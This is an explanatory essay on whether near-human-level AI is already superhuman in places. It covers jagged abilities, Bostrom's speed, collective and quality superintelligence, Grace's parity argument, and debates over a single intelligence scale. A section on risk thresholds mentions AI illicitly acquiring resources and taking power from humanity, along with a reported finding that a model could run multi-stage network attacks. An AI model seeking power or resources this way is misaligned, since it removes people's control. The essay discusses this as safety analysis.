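# Whether Roughly Human-Level AI Is Already Superhuman in Some Respects

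## Human-level, superhuman and uneven abilities

Human-level AI usually means an artificial intelligence as capable as people. Superhuman AI is better than the best people at some stated task, though not necessarily better overall. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, know more subjects than any one person and produce text far faster, yet they fail at some things that most people do easily. They don't fit well with much of the writing on the subject, which assumes that a machine first catches up with people and then passes them. So it is unclear whether "human-level" marks a real moment in their development, and whether their speed and numbers start to matter before that moment or only after it.

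Some of the best models of 2024 scored around 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, but struggled to count how often two lines cross. The policy researcher Helen Toner compared these results in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She guessed that her three-year-old could probably count the crossings within a year but would still be nowhere near able to answer the science questions.

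In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) showed four models 1,800 images of two bent lines and asked whether the lines crossed zero, one or two times. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. GPT-4o scored 42%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, scored 75%. The researchers expected humans to score 100% but did not measure this. In some small open models, the part that processes images held enough information to get the crossings right more than 99% of the time, but the language part failed to turn it into a correct answer.

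This contrast no longer holds for newer models. The line-crossing task may not be entirely solved, since researchers still use it, as in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), but gaps of this kind can close within one model generation. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two successive Google models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%. Specific examples therefore go out of date quickly, but the pattern behind them may or may not disappear too.

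A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is roughly 120,000 tokens. Processing each token takes computing power. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it, and it limits how many copies can work at once and for how long. An agent is a model set up to take many steps towards a goal, with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Most disputes about human-level AI are about agents, because a model that only answers questions leaves the rest of the job to a person.

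### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

The observation that different tasks are hard for machines and for people is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, while it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at drawing the boxes only in the 2010s.

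Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode a billion years of experience and work so well that we do not notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because we are new to it. It need not be hard for a machine, which does not share our evolutionary history.

Narayanan (2026) objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody ever tested the paradox, and that it may result from a selection effect. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting. If both groups are excluded, the remaining tasks are all easy for one and hard for the other, as the paradox claims. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox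 until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012 and 2013.

This seems right as an objection to the paradox as a law of nature. It does less damage to the weaker claim in Erdil's version, that difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to difficulty for machines, and an uneven profile requires only the weaker claim. Tic-tac-toe supports that claim, and also shows that which tasks are easy for AI depends on the AI. A short conventional program plays it perfectly, but poor play at tic-tac-toe was among the language model failures that people were sharing in 2024.

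*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers, brought the word "jagged" into the discussion. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, recalls in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that the team wanted a term for AI doing some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that did not match people's sense of what is difficult. The frontier is the limit of what the AI can do, and it is jagged because some tasks fall well inside it while others that seem about equally hard to a person fall well outside. A worker therefore can't tell from how hard a task looks whether the AI can do it.

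In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*. His examples included models that solved complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and models that recognised thousands of species of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. He noted that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. He did not think the models' failures were fundamental, and he expected better training methods to deal with them.

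Because of that correlation, an employer can infer that someone who passes a law exam probably has similar skills. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that this inference fails for AI. People who write tests for humans also assume that no one taking them has memorised large portions of the internet. A model's human-level score on such an exam therefore shows only that it can score that well on the exam, and claims about its other abilities need other evidence.

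Karpathy later offered a reason for the mismatch in a year-end review quoted by hsu.cy (2025). He argued that human brains adapted to help a tribe survive in the jungle, while language models are trained to imitate human text, collect rewards on mathematical puzzles and win users' votes. This is close to Moravec's argument, with training in place of evolution.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure an uneven profile. For each task they take the model's score $x$ and compare it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of people's scores:

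$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They cap $z$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength does not swamp the rest. Their jaggedness index $J$ is then the standard deviation of the model's $z$-scores across $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with an example of only two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, while people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives $z = 1.99$. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored below the human average, with $z = -1.02$. The resulting unevenness index is 1.50. A system that beat people by the same margin at every task would have an index of zero, because the index measures unevenness rather than overall level. Because people are the reference, a "smooth" profile is one with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses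 as ours. They acknowledge this and call the concept anthropocentric.

A system reaches parity when it matches people on every ability in a stated set, meaning no $z$ is below zero. Its floor is the level of its weakest ability in that set. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.49 above the human mean on the two tasks, but its floor was a full standard deviation below that mean, so it was better than human on average without reaching parity. Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.29 and 0.47, did reach parity, though this result depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. It also depends on who the comparison group is. The mathematics baseline comes from a group that Morris and colleagues treat as experts, and the puzzle baseline does not, so "human-level" means something different for each task.

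### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The most widely used account of how a mind could exceed ours comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its third chapter distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a mind with ordinary human abilities that works far faster than a human one. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times the speed of the biological original, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed equal 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years without a break. Outside events would seem extremely slow to such a mind, and any work that had to wait for them would go no faster than before.

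A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls corporations the nearest existing example, though Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than any present human group. Such a system does best on work that can be split into parts. In *Superintelligence 5*, her reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace argues that one person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only somewhat sooner than one. Groups also have to spend time and effort on communication between their members. She concludes that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable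 collective could, except possibly when the collective's members know different things and think differently.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares the difference to that between people and other animals. A chimpanzee's brain running a thousand times faster would presumably still not produce a proof in number theory, and a quality superintelligence would exceed our intelligence roughly as we exceed the chimpanzee's.

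Speed and numbers differ from quality in that neither requires a thought that a human could not have. A doctoral student could take each step in the emulation's thesis, and a person could do the work of each member of the collective. Speed and numbers only increase how many such steps happen in a day. The total may still be beyond any actual person, who can't put a thousand years of continuous work into one problem, so the line between more thinking and better thinking is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Bostrom also argues that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", meaning that any of them could eventually build the other two.

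### Speed and numbers before parity

AI is usually expected to reach human level first and become superintelligent later. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) asked how quickly the second step would follow the first. In his 2014 book, he draws a curve on which machine intelligence passes the human level, then a "crossover" where the AI itself supplies most of the further improvement, then the level of all human civilisation, and finally strong superintelligence. Grace, in *Superintelligence 6*, thinks Bostrom probably meant the curve's shape as an example and not a prediction. Toner criticises a more recent chart, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, that labels successive models as a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student, and extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Such a chart gives each model a single level at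 any one time, so it cannot show a system that is ahead of people in some respects and behind in others.

Current systems seem to have gained two advantages over humans before reaching parity with them on many tasks. Bostrom listed easy duplication among the advantages of digital minds, and language models have had it from the start, because anyone with the trained model and enough inference compute can run another copy. The models also read and write much faster than people.

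By Bostrom's definitions, this does not make them speed superintelligences. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only faster, and today's models are faster but cannot do all of it. How useful their speed is without the full range of abilities is much less obvious. If a task includes a step the model cannot do, a faster model only reaches that step sooner. But if the model succeeds at the step one time in twenty and an easy check shows when it has, speed and copies may be nearly as good as competence.

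People take four positions on this question. Some hold that human-level AI would already be superhuman, because a system that matched people at everything would also keep its speed, breadth of knowledge and ability to be copied. Others hold that no scale of intelligence has a human level on it, and that the milestone results from measuring machines against ourselves. A third group replies that a useful threshold can be defined if one states whose performance counts, at which tasks and at what cost. A fourth group judges a system by its weakest ability among those a job requires, since, as Mollick puts it, "a system is only as functional as its worst components." Some of these positions are compatible, and many people hold more than one.

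Five factual questions divide them:

- How large are the advantages of AI systems over people in knowledge, speed and endurance?
- How long a task can an agent finish reliably? (The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.)
- Do many copies working together achieve much more than one, or do coordination costs and shared mistakes eat up the gain?
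- Have speed and numbers already made AI research itself go faster?
- Are the abilities of AI systems becoming more even as the systems improve?

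## The view that human-level AI would already be superhuman

Katja Grace made the basic argument for this view in a note for her online reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence Reading Group*, 2014). People have many different mental skills, and a machine is unlikely to acquire them all at the same pace. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every one of them, a machine does not qualify until its slowest skill catches up. By then its other skills will have kept improving, perhaps for years. Grace concludes that the first human-level machine may therefore seem "very super-human" rather than human-level.

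Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argues that the term "human-level AI" suggests an AI competing with people on an even footing, when a machine that met the definition would be what we normally call extremely superhuman. For example, any human-level AI built at that time would have been far better than people at arithmetic.

An invented example gives an idea of how large the lead could be. Take five abilities, set the human level of each at 1, and let all five double every year but reach the human level in different years. An ability that reaches it in year $t_i$ then stands, in year $t$, at

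$$L_i(t) = 2^{\,t-t_i}$$

The last of the five arrives in year 10:

| Ability | Year it reaches the human level | Level in year 10 (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 0 | 1,024 |
| Translating | 3 | 128 |
| Programming | 6 | 16 |
| Designing experiments | 8 | 4 |
| Running a long project | 10 | 1 |

When this system first matches people at everything, its average ability is about 24 times the human level (using the geometric mean, which suits ratios).

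The gap in this example does not depend on skills developing at different rates, as Grace described. All five abilities double yearly, but recall starts 1,024 times further along than project work. If everything doubled every six months instead, the last ability would reach human level sooner, but the others would be just as far ahead. The lead shrinks only if the weak abilities improve faster than the strong ones, for instance because the strong ones have stopped improving.

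One could instead call a system human-level when it is competitive with a person, better at some things and worse at others. Such a system wouldn't match people evenly across skills either. In the example, the average ability reaches 1 in year 5.4, when the system is 42 times better than people at recall and has a twenty-fourth of their ability to run a project. Grace considered this meaning and thought people rarely use it because it is hard to define.

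The weakest part of the example is probably the assumption that ability can keep doubling forever. Some tasks have no room above the human level. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe program plays no better than a careful adult. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes a conjecture by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, that intelligence in general has an upper bound. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, and he thinks smart people are already fairly close to the bound. If he is right, an ability such as experiment design might pass the human level and then barely improve. But he also expects machines to have greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, which he counts as separate from intelligence. His conjecture would therefore remove part of the lead in the table but would not change the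 top row.

AI has in fact gained different abilities in different years. It could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and has written code autonomously only since 2025, as the newsletter Philosophical Multicore points out, and it now answers century-old conjectures every week. This mostly fits Grace's argument, but her own example, arithmetic, fits badly. By 2021 computers had been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, yet the language models running on them still got sums wrong, because the skill was not in the system that was acquiring the others. Grace's argument works only for skills that end up together in one system, and much of the disagreement about it is over whether they do.

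### Any cost and human cost

A machine could match people at everything and still be far too expensive to use. AI Impacts, which also published Grace's 2015 piece, asks in its reference page *Human-Level AI* (2014) whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level. People use the term both for a machine that matches a person at any cost and for one that does so for what it costs to employ a person. Grace suspects that people often imagine the two arriving together only because they have never distinguished between them.

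The any-cost meaning matters for how people would react to such a machine and whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources. The human-cost meaning matters for jobs, very fast economic growth and whether AI development could speed itself up. The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts describes used a stricter definition than either, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

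It is hard to guess how long it would take to get from human-level AI at any cost to human-level AI that costs no more than a person. AI Impacts noted that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap, but also that an early human-level system might be much slower than a person. A machine that costs $10 billion a year would be 50,000 times as expensive as a worker who costs $200,000. Its cost would fall to the worker's in under five years if it dropped tenfold every year, or in almost sixteen if it halved every year.

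Cost affects only one of the two reasons for thinking that human-level AI would already be superhuman. Because its abilities would be uneven, even a single copy of a ten-billion-dollar machine would recall facts better than any person. But it would have an advantage from speed and numbers only if copies were cheap, and at ten billion dollars each there would be very few of them.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described what could follow if human-level AI needed little hardware in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Factories were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. He supposed that each chip could run an AI as efficient as a person, with no major weakness. Such an AI could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week, and would have far more education than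 any person. If each did the work of 40 existing workers, the labour available for AI research would grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. This result depends mostly on the assumption that one chip can run one very capable worker. If each worker needed a thousand chips, the total would be in the hundreds of thousands, still several times the original workforce but a much smaller increase.

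### Thresholds that matter for risk

Some writers on AI risk argue that "human-level" is the wrong thing to watch for, although many discussions treat the moment when AI matches people at everything as the start of the danger. They go further than Grace, who warned in 2014 that predictions about human-level machines might come true before any machine technically qualified. They worry about AI greatly speeding up research, becoming able to take power from people, and transforming the economy. Each of these requires a particular set of abilities, and it's doubtful that any requires the full human set. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* notes that an AI does not have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous.

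Grace's reasoning then applies to the smaller set. Suppose that speeding up research takes only three of the five abilities in the table: recall, programming and experiment design. A system matches people at all three in year 8, so it can speed up research two years before it matches them at everything. At that point it is 256 times better than people at recall and four times better at programming, but has only a quarter of their ability to run a long project. The date could be earlier if a large strength can make up for a weakness, as deep search made up for poorer judgement in chess programs.

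Shulman told Patel that he would place the threshold for AI research at the point where AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do, raising their effective productivity by 50 or 100%. A much smaller gain, such as the 0.1% a fax machine might add to office productivity, would not lead to explosive progress. At that threshold, improvements in AI software that used to double the value of a given amount of computing power every eight months might do so every four, and the resulting better AI would shorten the next doubling again. This feedback is called an intelligence explosion.

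Shulman expects the systems that start an intelligence explosion to be much weaker than people in some respects, and to make up for this partly by doing what AI does cheaply. Thousands of calls to a weaker model might do the work of one person. A program can run the same question through a model many times and take the majority answer, use the model's predictions to guide a long search, or have the model generate huge numbers of practice problems for training. He concludes that human-level AI, meaning a system with no weaknesses relative to people, would come "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion" rather than at its start.

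The case about taking power is more speculative. In a 2026 essay that Asia Times reprinted, the economics writer Noah Smith notes that people came to dominate the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees and worse hearing than rabbits. He bets that present AI could already defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and end-to-end automated production of AI. Few people would accept that bet as stated, and two of his three conditions concern the machinery the AI would control more than its intelligence. But he does identify particular things to watch, and parity with people is not one of them. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for superhuman strategic ability instead, and calls it far more important than the thresholds people are using. Particular dangerous abilities can certainly rise quickly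 on their own. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

AI could replace workers even without a complete set of human-level skills. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If the same happened in every trade, people could lose all their jobs to machines that had not reached human level in any of them.

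There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this extension. First, nobody knows which abilities belong in each set. If doing AI research well requires learning new things as efficiently as people do, planning over months, and judging which ideas are worth pursuing, then the set needed for research may contain nearly everything that AI still lacks, and AI would complete it at about the same time as it reached parity. Second, the human level may be the wrong threshold even for a single ability. A system exactly as good as one researcher speeds up research about as much as hiring one more researcher. Any large acceleration would have to come from the system's speed, its breadth of knowledge or the number of copies running, and would depend on how big those advantages are and whether the research can use them.

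In the reading group's discussion, one participant argued that checking whether a machine can do everything a person can is "not the correct test" for danger. Another largely agreed but replied that broadly human abilities are sufficient for concern, though not necessary. That seems like the most defensible way to use the term "human-level" in safety work, with parity as a good reason for alarm and its absence as only weak grounds for reassurance.

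### The calculator objection

Many animals, tools and programs already outperform people at particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's examples: bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs are better at chess. Grace adds the microscope, and notes that a company may pay more for one than for a worker. None of these has the traits that make people care about human-level AI, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work. If a language model's superhuman qualities are of this kind, then to call it superhuman is to say little more than that it runs on a computer. A person with a calculator and a search engine has many of the same advantages.

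Smith argues that computers had superhuman speed and memory long before 2022, but lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise loosely defined patterns, so a person had to supply those at every step. Language models now combine these abilities, at a roughly human level, with a computer's speed and memory, and he calls the result superintelligence already. Bostrom reserves that word for systems that greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, but Smith's point about combining the abilities doesn't depend on the word. A calculator speeds up only the arithmetic in a person's work, whereas a model that can read a paper, see what it implies and go on to the next one can read a whole literature in minutes.

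The best test of this reply is whether a broadly competent system has done something that neither its competence nor a computer's advantages would have achieved alone. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős believed that when $n$ points are placed on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The model constructed arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for infinitely many values of $n$ and some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

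The construction brought deep tools from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. A calculator could not have found that connection, and many geometers had thought about the problem without finding it. Broad knowledge probably helped, since few geometers know that much number theory, but the model also had to carry a long argument through to the end. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. This is fairly strong evidence that one system now has both the surplus and the competence, at least in mathematics.

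Smith's other examples are more mixed. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that people would not go through a thousand of Erdős's problems to pick out the dozen easiest, which is roughly what AI systems were doing. In this case, moderate skill produces real results because the systems don't tire. Smith also describes an experiment that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested 6,000 combinations per round and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month. But robots did the testing, and a person could have directed the same robots. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model.

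In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that, with limited energy and computing power, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that spreads its resources over many. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. If they are right, the largest superhuman abilities will keep appearing in specialised systems, as they did in chess programs, and a general system will be a less impressive all-rounder. The theorem covers all possible problems, though, and real ones share a lot of structure, so practice on one can help with another. The unit-distance result also counts against their prediction, because it came from a general-purpose model. And a general system can call on a specialised one, much as a person uses a calculator, but it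 can make thousands of such calls in the time a person takes to type one.

Researchers still disagree about how broad the models' competence is. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises an argument by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks that frontier language models already meet two of three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The two are adequate conversation and expert performance, which includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The remaining, superhuman level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people reach either. But passing expert tests is different from holding a job. The reply to the calculator objection therefore works best where a model has both a superhuman ability and all the other skills a task requires, as in finding proofs. Where a model lacks one of those skills, it is more like a very good calculator,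 because a person still has to supply what is missing.

### What would count against the view

A whole brain emulation running at the brain's normal speed would be human-level without being superhuman at any skill, even arithmetic. So Grace's conclusion is a prediction about how AI develops, and it could be false for some routes to human-level AI even if it is true for language models.

The most direct evidence against this view would be a language model that matches people on a wide set of abilities and is only slightly better than them on nearly all of those. This would happen if the abilities that reached human level first levelled off just above it while the others caught up, or if training a model in its weak areas made it worse in its strong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on Morris and colleagues' two tests fit Grace's prediction, with a small lead over people on the visual puzzles and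 a much larger one in the mathematics competition. Two tests are very little evidence, however, and the competition has only 15 questions, so even a perfect score would have been only slightly higher. Once a model answers nearly every question on such a test, its score can't show whether its ability is still improving. That requires measures without a fixed maximum, such as speed, the number of subjects a model has mastered or the difficulty of the open problems it can solve.

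The extension to risk would fail in a different case, if AI systems became strongly superhuman at programming and recall and researchers used them everywhere, but AI research went no faster until the systems gained the last missing ability.Parity, or something very close to it, would then have been the right threshold to watch.

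## The view that no scale of intelligence has a human level

Grace treats the human level as a point on a scale and argues only that AI will be well past that point in most respects when it arrives. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that such a scale exists. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings on one line from less to more intelligent.

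They find this linear model in Bostrom, whose curve rises past human parity to strong superintelligence, and in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to broaden until it had human abilities. On this model, a chess program ranks below people even though it beats all of them at chess, because it can do so little else. Anyone who expects intelligence to grow exponentially also needs the model, because only a quantity can grow exponentially.

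Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level" a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people revise it when a machine reaches it, as they did after computers mastered chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. It is arguably unprincipled because it measures all other species against one. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic and can hold few things in mind at once.

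The first complaint is the easiest to answer, since anyone can write down a test in advance and stick to it. The third does not seem decisive either. Sea level is an arbitrary zero for altitude, but a mountain still has a definite height above it, and people have obvious reasons to compare machines with themselves. But this defence works only if intelligence is a quantity like altitude, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main claim is that it is not.

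### One number from many abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are a great many of both, and no correct list of them. Anyone who wants a single score has to choose a list and decide how much each item counts, and another equally plausible choice will give a different score.

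An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Two AI systems and a person take four tests, each marked out of 100. An exam board weights the tests at 40, 30, 20 and 10%, in the order of the table's columns. An employer reverses these weights.

| | Recalling facts | Solving maths problems | Interpreting visual scenes | Running a long project | Exam board's total | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
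| System A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 25 | 73.5 | 46.5 |
| System B | 70 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 62 | 55.5 |
| Person | 40 | 45 | 90 | 85 | 56 | 74 |

Both systems are superhuman by the exam board's weights and subhuman by the employer's, and A is the better of the two by the exam board's weights but the worse by the employer's. Neither set of weights is unreasonable, and better measurement would not resolve the disagreement, because the exam board and the employer agree on every individual score.

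Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the same point formally. He writes the generality of an agent $a$ with a resource budget $b$ as its average performance $\Pi$ over tasks $\tau$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$:

$$G_\mu(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,a,b)\big]$$

The exam board and the employer use different distributions $\mu$, and the formula can't be calculated until someone picks one. Majumdar calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison rather than a definition, partly because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. He concludes that claims about general intelligence are undefined, not false, until someone specifies the tasks and resources they refer to.

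A system that scored above 90 on all four tests would beat the person under any weights. The arbitrary choice of weights matters only when each side is ahead on some tests, which has been true of language models and people so far.

Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using these tests to weight different abilities, because a score that correlates with other abilities in people need not do so in machines. Mitchell made a similar objection about exams.

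### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a savant system, which greatly exceeds people in some abilities and has serious deficits in others. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), Schneider counts language models as savants. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. She calls both savants and superintelligences "hyperintelligent."

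Schneider distinguishes two meanings of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the weaker sense, a general intelligence combines information from different areas and responds flexibly to new situations, as dogs, octopuses and, in her view, current chatbots do. "Strict AGI" means a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. She doubts that anyone will build one from language models, because even after fixing all their deficits, a developer would have to make them slower and less knowledgeable to match a person. A savant could therefore become superintelligent without first being a strict AGI, and people waiting for strict AGI as a warning would get no warning.

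So far this is close to Grace's view. Someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can accept all of it, because a system that never resembles a person must still pass the human level overall, just as every climber passes the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit, whichever path they take. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this reasoning but think intelligence has no well-defined maximum or human level to correspond to the summit and the three-quarter mark.

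One proposal is to call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". These words describe how much minds resemble ours, without ranking their intelligence. A system can resemble us in what it does or in how it does it. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either because it did not evolve and has no body to feed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their view to imply that a single odd mistake proves little. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice but that make an image classifier mislabel it. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that such mistakes show the classifier understands nothing. Nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions.

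This seems right about what a failure shows about intelligence, but the failure can still do harm. An employer who needs photographs read correctly will care about an error even if it comes from a reasonable process.

### Judging adaptability instead

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, argue that people are not general either. They treat Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, as the peak of human adaptation to chess. Programs on ordinary computers now play far better than he does. The researchers conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

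Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, but the reply is more relevant to comparing actual people with actual machines. But the chess example also shows that a single task can have a clear human level. Carlsen's results mark the top of the human range, and programs play above it. A human level becomes hard to define only when someone combines chess with all other tasks.

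They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which avoids an endless checklist of existing ones.

Adaptability is probably a better thing to measure than ability in a system meant to do new work, but a single figure for it needs weights too, because a system may learn programming languages faster than people and learn to drive more slowly. The result also depends on whether one counts hours, examples or computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", but they do not define that word, which leaves part of the choice of weights open. Their definition still compares the system with people at every task people can do.

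### Ranks without distances

Even a measure that ranks systems correctly may not show how far apart they are. If one student gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at the subject, but that doesn't mean she knows 50% more of it, because the gap between the scores depends on which questions the examiner chose.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the most careful attempts at a common scale. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Their formula gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

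$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini is slightly larger than the step from o1-mini to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also give a formula that converts capability into a time horizon, which fits the available data well ($R^2 = 0.85$). The formula gives the three models time horizons of about 4 minutes, 30 minutes and 3 hours, which makes the second step almost six times as large as the first. The models are in the same order on both scales, but which advance is larger depends on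 the scale used.

The choice of scale also affects how trends look. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which makes a straight line on a chart. Measured in time horizons, the same progress is a 7.6-fold increase every year. A reader might expect steady improvement from a chart of the first measure and explosive growth from a chart of the second. Neither chart is wrong, and there is no agreed unit of capability for deciding which shape is right. The units of the first scale come largely from the curve that Ho and colleagues assumed, and a somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

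This objection affects the invented example in the previous section, where five abilities doubled every year and the system was on average 24 times better than people when it reached parity. Such multiples are meaningful only if an ability has a true zero and equal units, which recall might have and experiment design probably does not. Grace's conclusion requires only that at parity no ability is below the human level and most are above it, which we can judge by ranking the system against people on each ability. The objection doesn't apply to claims about speed, price and the number of copies, because these do have proper units.

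### Benchmark scores that rise together

Ho and colleagues' results are also the best evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number per model accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. It should predict scores badly if abilities were as independent as the linear model's critics suggest.

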